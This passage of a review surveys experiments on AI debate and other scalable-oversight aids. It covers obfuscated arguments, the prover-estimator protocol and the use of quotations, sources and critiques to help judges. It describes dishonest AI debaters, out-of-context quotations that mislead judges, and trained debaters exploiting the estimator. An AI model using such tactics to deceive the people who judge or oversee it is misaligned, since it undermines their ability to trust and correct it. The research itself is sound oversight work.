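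| | Written arguments, 2022 | Live debates, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds or five minutes | Only what debaters quoted |
| Replies | None, or one per side | As many as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | Yes |
| People arguing | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| People judging | Online workers | The same group as the debaters |
| Compared with | The story, with or without quotations | One adviser |

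Any of these changes might explain the better result. Judges who cannot search the story have to pay attention to the arguments. Debaters who lie risk being exposed if there can always be another round. Judges who can ask questions can clear up misunderstandings, and the pilots suggest that this helped, though the team did not measure by how much.

Michael and colleagues changed all of these features together, along with the comparison condition, so their experiment cannot show which change mattered. The 2023 study also had no group of judges who saw only the debaters' quotations, and such judges might have done nearly as well as those who read the whole debate.

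To separate these explanations, experimenters would need to change one feature at a time, for example by running the same live debates without letting the judge ask questions. A ten-point difference was barely detectable with 250 human sessions, so detecting the smaller effect of a single feature would take many more sessions.

### Obfuscated arguments

In one of the last slides of his talk, Bowman asks what happens if the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge. A dishonest debater could create this situation on purpose. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in debates they ran at OpenAI about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. In 2020, Barnes described it as the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion rests on many steps. Both debaters know that at least one step must be wrong, but neither can tell which.

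For example, a computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime, but finding its factors may take far too long. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false but has to guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the opponent has to guess again.

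If one step in a thousand is false, checking a random step exposes the lie in only one debate in a thousand. The judge cannot reject every long argument, because true conclusions sometimes need them too. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge hears one debater insist that it contains a mistake while every step that anyone checks looks fine.

The proof that debate can settle very hard questions assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step in an argument. Real debaters have limits, and making a flawed argument can be much easier than finding its flaw, which weakens the theoretical case for debate.

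Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debaters could point to exact quotations and their judges could ask questions, neither of which was possible in the physics debates. The questions debated may also have been too easy for the problem to arise. In a comment on the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Geoffrey Irving said that later experiments had too little statistical power to detect the problem. Barnes recommended using engaged, well-trained judges and requiring debate to be highly reliable, not just better than a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

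### The prover-estimator reply

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make debaters write out their whole argument, but this gives up much of what makes debate efficient. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed giving the two debaters different jobs instead:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the case for that answer into smaller claims.
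2. The estimator says how likely the smaller claims are to be true, both individually and in combination.
3. The prover picks one claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

The estimator never has to find the false step. It only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong. In the last round, the prover's reward is

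a(y − p)

where p is the estimator's probability for the claim and y is 1 if the person accepts it and 0 otherwise. The value of a is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Earlier rounds use a similar reward, based on whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its previous one. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can consistently give each claim a probability of 90 per cent and give zero probability to all ten being true. If the prover challenges one of the 90 per cent estimates as too low, it has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 0.9. On average, the prover therefore gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

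An honest prover can still beat a dishonest estimator. If the estimator starts with a false probability, it must eventually contradict itself or disagree with the person who judges the last claim. Rewards grow each round, so the prover gains more at that point than it could have lost earlier.

These results depend on several assumptions.

**The honest argument must be stable**, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10.

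Less stable arguments also take longer to train on. With d levels of claims, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows as ρ^d. For five levels, this is about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

The protocol rejects a true answer if the prover has only an unstable argument for it. This makes debate less useful but does not make it accept false answers. Mathematical proofs are a likely example of unstable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them by computer instead. The original proof of their main theorem used a faulty definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

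An honest prover can win only if it can correctly judge every smaller claim in its own argument. The estimator also needs roughly the same knowledge as the prover. Irving acknowledges in the forum discussion that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator cannot defend against.

The human verdict must be reliable. A person who consistently misjudges the final claims could reward the wrong side. Even with a reliable person, honesty is guaranteed to be the better strategy only on average, so some debates may still end with the wrong verdict.

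The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because the construction it uses would need access to the right answers. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so arguments would have to be broken into only a few claims at a time.

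Barnes praised the technical work but replied on the forum that the protocol does not solve the original examples. Judges could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. For Barnes, the difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, which the stability assumption excludes. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that their result does not show how many real questions have stable arguments.

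In an early attempt to train models with this protocol, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used questions from QuALITY and found that the models did not learn to argue truthfully. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say that small scale alone does not explain it. But both debaters were versions of a language model with only about one billion parameters, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether more capable models could learn to play the game honestly.

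## Arguments written by language models

The GPT-4 debaters of 2023 lied unconvincingly and kept repeating their quotations, but model-written arguments take less work to produce. Michael and colleagues spent months collecting 413 sessions, while Khan and colleagues collected more than 6,000 human judgements for their 2024 experiments. Researchers can also vary a debater's skill by switching to another model or by generating many drafts and keeping the best one.

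Models can argue about almost any topic, including ones on which the judge already has an opinion. A judge that is also a model may know the answer from its training. Experimenters then have to find out what the judge believed before reading the arguments, or they can't tell what the arguments added.

### Debates about hidden stories

Khan and colleagues kept the QuALITY questions, the stories hidden from the judges and the verified quotations from the 2023 design. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued both sides for three rounds. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. Debaters had up to 150 words per round and consultants up to 300, so judges read about the same amount in both formats.

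The team trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. Choosing the most accurate people would have required an answer key, which a supervisor of a more capable system would not have. In the main test, judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and never learned whether they were right.

| Accuracy | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
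| Question and options only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The unaided human score comes from a small separate test, so the 28-point gain is approximate. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is the same size as in 2023, but the evidence for it is stronger (p = 0.001 when judges only read the transcripts).

In some debates, judges could question the debaters between rounds, and in others the same judges read a finished transcript. Their accuracy was the same either way, but model judges did worse when a model asked questions. In the 2023 pilots, questions had seemed to help because debates often ended too early without them. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, which removes that problem and may explain why questions made no difference.

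The researchers also read all 161 sessions in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 67 per cent of these debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 74 per cent of these consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Much of the benefit to judges may have come from the quotations. In a separate test, model judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Parrish and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that snippets helped people and written arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues did not run the quotations-only test with people, but 13 of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

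### Measuring persuasiveness

If honest debaters lose because they argue poorly, better debaters should make judges more accurate. To test this, Khan and colleagues measured skill by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. Calculating the win rate doesn't require an answer key, so developers could also use it on questions that lack one.

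They then turned the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

With 16 drafts each, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and the older GPT-3.5 had −60. The rating formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76 per cent of debates between them.

Twenty debaters built from four models competed in a tournament judged by a model. They were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled.

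More persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge a share c of the time when defending the right answer and a share w when defending the wrong one. With half the consultants on each side,

Accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2

If a consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and always convinced the judge, the judge's accuracy would be 50 per cent. More persuasive arguments improve accuracy only if they make the judge accept right answers more often by a larger margin than they do wrong ones. Khan and colleagues found that choosing among more drafts increased acceptance of wrong answers more. They suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for right answers, leaving more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

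When both debaters become more persuasive, their gains largely cancel out because only one can win. Greater skill can still affect the result if it helps one side more than the other. On QuALITY, it helped the honest side more, perhaps because better debaters find better quotations and the story contains more of them for the right answer. The stronger debaters did use a larger number of genuine quotations, and longer ones.

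The ratings are a less reliable guide to what persuades people. Human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with those two, although the ratings predict that Claude 2.1 would beat GPT-3.5 in 69 per cent of debates. All these models had also received training that encourages honesty, so the experiment provides little evidence about models practised at deception.

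### When nothing is hidden from the judge

When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help by showing the judge part of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps without this advantage. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, including QuALITY, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden, and the last combined text with images.

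Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments, and four models served as judges. The researchers compared each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
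| Gemini Pro 1.5, same as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse |

When questions came with an article, judges did best by reading it themselves. Debate gave them only part of the article's content. On questions with images, debate made no significant difference.

Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the two debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice in a debate than in a consultancy, but slightly worse at accepting a right one. Their overall accuracy was higher with consultancy on the tasks with a hidden article.

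Persuasiveness was also less closely linked to accuracy than on QuALITY alone. Right answers were often easier to defend, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's rating. Choosing the best of four drafts raised a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. The judges were also early models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, again with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

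Debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than a lone proposer in three of five pairings of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

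The result suggests that debate can help without hidden text if a debater notices something the judge would have missed and the judge can verify it. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the two conditions because they always occurred together.

### Judges who already hold a view

People often already have an opinion on a disputed question. The stories in QuALITY were chosen to avoid this, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is about COVID-19, a subject on which opinions are strong. The researchers took 121 true or false claims from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones.

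Judges first said whether a claim was true. They then questioned two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds and judged the claim again. The models had scientific sources to cite. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| Accuracy, before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
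| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges with mainstream views were initially only slightly more accurate than the sceptics, perhaps because a general belief doesn't always settle a specific claim. For example, someone who believes masks work could still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks.

Debate helped both judges with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points for the mainstream group and a non-significant 5 points for sceptics. The lead did not vary significantly with prior belief in a statistical model (p = 0.13), so the evidence that debate helps people with mainstream views more is weak.

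In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched answers in about 60 per cent of sessions where the consultant argued against their first answer. Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after talking to a consultant who argued for the wrong one. These results seem to contradict the paper's claim that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them.

In the published counts, judges were right 84 per cent of the time with an honest consultant (one arguing for the right answer), 37 per cent with a dishonest one and 70 per cent after a debate. If those rates held, judges would be as accurate with consultancy as with debate once the consultant was right about 70 per cent of the time. The same calculation for the 2023 debates between people gave 86 per cent.

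Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, though it was still poor. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always saying 50 per cent.

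The team also used GPT-4o as the judge. When told to answer as a person with a particular background and set of beliefs, it was right after 78.5 per cent of debates in which the debaters were shown that profile. Without a profile, it scored 69.8 per cent, about the same as people. GPT-4o may have learned many of these claims in training, so its scores are hard to compare with people's scores.

### Unfamiliar science topics

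In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs that people hold less firmly. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as mirror molecules, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, for a total of 100 pairs.

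Each topic also has a general belief that makes the false statements sound plausible. For example, someone who thinks no reliable supersonic aircraft has ever existed will probably reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative is that the government paid for exploratory research and concluded such flights were not viable.

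Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of up to 100 words each. It had no hidden text to quote and no program to verify its claims. The debaters had to stay consistent with the general belief behind their statement, so the dishonest one in this example had to explain away Concorde, a supersonic airliner that carried passengers for decades. That requirement may have made some lies easier to spot.

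The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no specialist checked them. At least one general belief in the answer key, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable because its truth depends on what counts as an organ.

The study analysed the decisions of 507 people, each of whom saw a single debate or consultancy. They chose between the two statements before and after seeing it. In one condition, the second choice was about a different pair from the same topic, to test whether what they had learned carried over. In two other conditions, people then discussed the debate with other people or with two models.

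| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, or from 38 to 53 people out of 92. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, a difference that remains significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Consultancy left accuracy about the same but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 per cent.

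Accuracy before the debate was low partly because of the study's design. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges to hold the false general belief, so they asked about that belief first and, where one side was too large, dropped some of its responses at random. Of the 92 people, 45 held the false belief. Before the debate, 20 per cent of those 45 chose the true statement, compared with 62 per cent of the other 47.

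Chance probably contributed too. The other conditions had a similar mix of beliefs but started at 50 to 52 per cent. A group that happens to start low tends to move back towards the average, so the debate may not have caused all of the 16-point gain.

The final score of 57.6 per cent is also not clearly better than guessing. With 92 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, and guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50 per cent about one time in six. Debate corrected many mistakes among people who started with the false belief, but they were still right only 44 per cent of the time afterwards.

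People in the study's two discussion conditions also answered the original question again straight after the debate, before talking to anyone. Adding them to the 92 gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. This ten-point gain is a better estimate than 16 points because it draws on more people. The confidence interval for the final figure is about 53 to 64 per cent, which is above the rate expected from guessing, though answers from people who read about the same topics are not fully independent.

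Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain, because only 80 people saw a consultant. The final scores of 57.6 and 48.8 per cent could easily differ by chance (p ≈ 0.25). Comparing how much each group changed gives a stronger result (p ≈ 0.03), but this comparison favours debate because the debate group started low. The evidence that debate carries over to related questions is also weak, since the score of 58.4 per cent was not significantly above chance.

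Model judges read the same debates, with mixed results.

| Model judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, were significant. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate and could still be misled by it. Even so, all five models were more accurate after the debate than the people were, which a reader might miss because of the paper's title.

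To give the models something to correct, the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. Their accuracy before the debate was then near 50 per cent. Debate raised it to about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61 per cent for GPT-4o, and made no significant difference for the other large models. These results are difficult to interpret because the researchers told each judge both to answer from its assigned belief and to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

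### How the studies compare

| Study | What the judge lacked | Judge | Comparison | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | People | One consultant | 88%, against 78% |
| Kenton and colleagues | An article, or only ability | Models | Answering alone | Usually better with a hidden article, mixed without |
| Elasky and colleagues | Ability | Models | One proposer | Better in three of five pairings |
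| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise | People with strong views | First answer, and one consultant | Up 7 points, against down 1 |
| Carro and colleagues | Familiarity with the topic | People, half with a false belief | First answer, and one consultant | Up 16 points, against down 3 |
| Carro and colleagues | Probably little | Models without an assigned belief | First answer | From up 6 points to down 25 |

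Compared with having no help, human judges gained the most when the story was hidden and they could trust the quotations. On COVID-19 and unfamiliar science, they gained about seven to ten points, counting all available judgements. Those smaller gains are probably closer to what debate would add for people who can't verify the evidence, although the studies also differ in their debaters, questions and judges.

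Comparing debate with a consultant is a poor way to judge how useful debate would be in practice, because it is much harder for debate to improve on a consultant who is usually right. Comparing people's answers before and after a debate avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the opposing arguments helped or whether a neutral summary of the same facts would have had the same effect. None of these studies gave human judges such a summary.

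### Groups of judges

Even a modest gain for each judge can be worth more when several people judge the same debate. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three judges are each right 88 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 96 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues found gains of about this size when they pooled up to six judgements of the same question. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent.

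By the same formula, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 44 per cent of the time, like the people who still held a false belief in the study by Carro and colleagues, a majority of three is right 41 per cent of the time. Judges who share a misconception also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would under the formula.

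Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting existing responses into 72 groups of three people who had read debates on the same statements but never met. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent afterwards (47 of 72 groups, with a confidence interval of about 54 to 75 per cent). This was the highest score for people in the study. Simple majority voting got 45 groups right, so the weighting made little difference.

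Within this average, groups in which most members held the true general belief reached 86 per cent, and groups in which most held the false one reached 44 per cent. The benefit of voting would therefore depend on how common the false belief is among the available judges.

Discussing a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 per cent.

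The effect of discussion on model judges' accuracy depended on who was in the group. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be due to chance. Panels of seven that mixed different models rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (p = 0.006). The mixed panels were also instructed to answer as people from different backgrounds, so the experiment cannot show whether the variety of models or of instructions helped. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer during discussion.

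## Quoted evidence, critiques and marked errors

In the debates described so far, judges mostly read arguments written to persuade them. Researchers have also tried giving judges something to check, such as a quotation from a source, a critique that points out a possible mistake, or a mark on the step where a solution goes wrong.

### Why checking matters

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to check. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, people have to trust the system or solve the maze themselves. If the system also draws the path, they can follow it and check that it crosses no walls.

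Some answers are easy to check in only one direction. A path that crosses no walls shows that a maze has a way out, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that there is no other way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one is little help without the shortest paths to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that drawing all three paths would help, but they did not test this.

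Checking can make even a poor system useful. Let a be the share of questions the system gets right and h the share a person gets right alone. If the person can always recognize the system's right answers, and otherwise solves the problem alone, their accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h

In Fok and Weld's example, a system that is right 10 per cent of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time would raise another person's accuracy from 50 to 85 per cent. Both results hold only if people do as well on the questions the system gets wrong as on the rest, which is optimistic because questions that are hard for the system tend to be hard for people too.

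Fok and Weld looked for this benefit in 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed people to check the system's answer in five tasks, and in all five, people with the system did better than either people or the system alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three, the system's answer and confidence gave the same benefit without an explanation.

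This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. They classified the written debates by Parrish and colleagues as not allowing checking, although judges could check the snippets, which did help. They classified the chat assistant tested by Bowman and colleagues as allowing checking, although participants had no text to check it against on the exam questions.

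By this standard, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the system reached its answer. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a readable explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning can hide the model's weaknesses and give people unjustified confidence. Fok and Weld agree that accurate descriptions of a system's reasoning can help people learn what it is good at. But they claim that for a single decision, it matters more whether the person can check the answer.

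### A quotation in and out of context

In an invented example, a judge has to decide whether the ferry to a small island stopped running in 1931 or 1938. The judge can't see the local history, which reads, "In 1930 the company announced that the ferry would close in 1931. The islanders protested, and the last crossing took place in 1938."

| Help | Text | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent justification for 1931 | Small ferries were losing passengers to road traffic by 1930, so a closure in 1931 fits the wider pattern. | Nothing about this ferry |
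| Relevant quotation for 1938 | "the last crossing took place in 1938" | The date, if the quotation is genuine |
| Quotation out of context for 1931 | "the ferry would close in 1931" | Only that the words are in the source |

Someone who had never seen the history could have written the justification. The quotation about the last crossing settles the question. The quotation about 1931 is also genuine, so the software used in the live debates would highlight it too, but it misleads because it leaves out that the 1931 event was only an announcement and that the islanders protested. A judge with access to the source would find the problem by reading one more sentence, but without access would need an opponent to quote the rest.

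People also cut real quotations this way. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy it took to build. The claim comes from a meme that shortened a longer statement. The full statement was that this might be true of badly placed windmills, but that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

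### Passages compared with explanations

Two early systems made quotations part of a language model's answer. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and collected passages to support its answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with exact quotations. Both teams wanted to make it easier for human raters to check facts.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026) tested whether passages help more than a model's explanation. The researchers had a model extract five details, such as the study's location and findings, from each of three articles about protecting threatened animals. All 15 answers were correct, so they also had the model write plausible wrong ones. For a study that used camera traps, for example, the wrong answer was drones with thermal cameras.

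Each of 162 people judged 15 answers, about 30 per cent of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third had a model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
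| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| False trust (calculated) | 11% | 9% | 21% |

Irons and colleagues show the results for wrong answers only in a chart, but the other figures imply them. If people accept a share A of all answers and judge a share C correctly, and exactly 30 per cent of the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers they accept is

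(A − C + 0.3) / 0.6

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.08), but people with the explanation were significantly worse at catching wrong answers. They were also as confident as the others.

Which kind of help is best depends on how often the system is wrong. People shown passages rejected about one right answer in six, which lowers accuracy more when most answers are right. If only 10 per cent of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 92 per cent with the explanation, 89 with the full article and 84 with the passages. The explanation leads to higher accuracy than the passages only when fewer than about 26 per cent of answers are wrong. Showing people explanations for and against a claim involved a similar trade-off in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

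The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had told the model to justify whatever answer it received, though it sometimes pointed out errors anyway. An AI trying to check the answers would probably have misled people less often.

Passages of a few paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a summary. For simple details such as a location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people did significantly better with the full article than with the explanation. They also did better with the full article than with the three paragraphs of passages, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

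### Whether people open the sources

Sources can help only if people read them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had answered wrongly, which partly explains why scores were low.

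| Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the system more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a source, and people opened one for only about 26 per cent of the answers that had any. When the system was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful.

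Links also made people more confident in wrong answers, raising average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale when there was no explanation. Some participants wrote that having links made an answer more credible. All the links were real and their content was mostly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a source supports the wrong answer.

Readers can check some explanations without any source. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30 per cent of the time with the contradictory explanations and 17 per cent with the consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference could also come from the questions.

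People read more of the evidence when it is easier to reach. Warren and colleagues put two documents one click away from each claim, and 64 per cent of their 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. The figure was 83 per cent among participants who had no written explanation, and 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one. Participants therefore seem to have used the explanation in place of some of the checking.

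Participants accepted 73 per cent of the system's right verdicts and 36 per cent of its wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to this. The study, which Sun's thesis reprints, can't show how much the evidence helped, because every participant had it. Participants could either accept a verdict or ask for more research, so they could reject a verdict without deciding that it was wrong. The researchers hid who wrote the documents, and some participants took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

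*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared showing raters evidence with giving them no help. The raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and single human raters 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

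The team therefore used human votes for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. When the human raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its verdict or reasoning, accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. People rated only about 15 per cent of the sentences, so the two-point overall rise amounts to a gain of about 14 points on those sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely too much on the AI.

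*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem with showing people a model's two most likely answers. On questions where the model had low confidence, seeing these answers raised human accuracy by 17 points when the model was right but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, as raters became more practised, quotations and search results stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed raters towards a verdict made them less accurate. Most other experiments on explanations last a single session, so they would not detect such a change.

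### Critiques

A judge who is given evidence must still find the mistake, which is hard when there is a lot to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read an AI agent's long record of its actions. With a critique, the judge has less searching to do because it points to a particular fault.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, collected tens of thousands of human-written critiques, corrections and ratings at OpenAI. Their task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They built the dataset in rounds:

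1. People wrote questions about more than 2,000 texts and summaries that answered them. The researchers trained a model on these.
2. People read the model's summaries, said whether each had a flaw, described the flaw and wrote a corrected summary.
3. After more training, the model wrote critiques of its own, and people said whether each one was valid and helpful.

In one example, a story about a king called Steve takes place in the video game Minecraft. The model summarized the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game, and the corrected version did.

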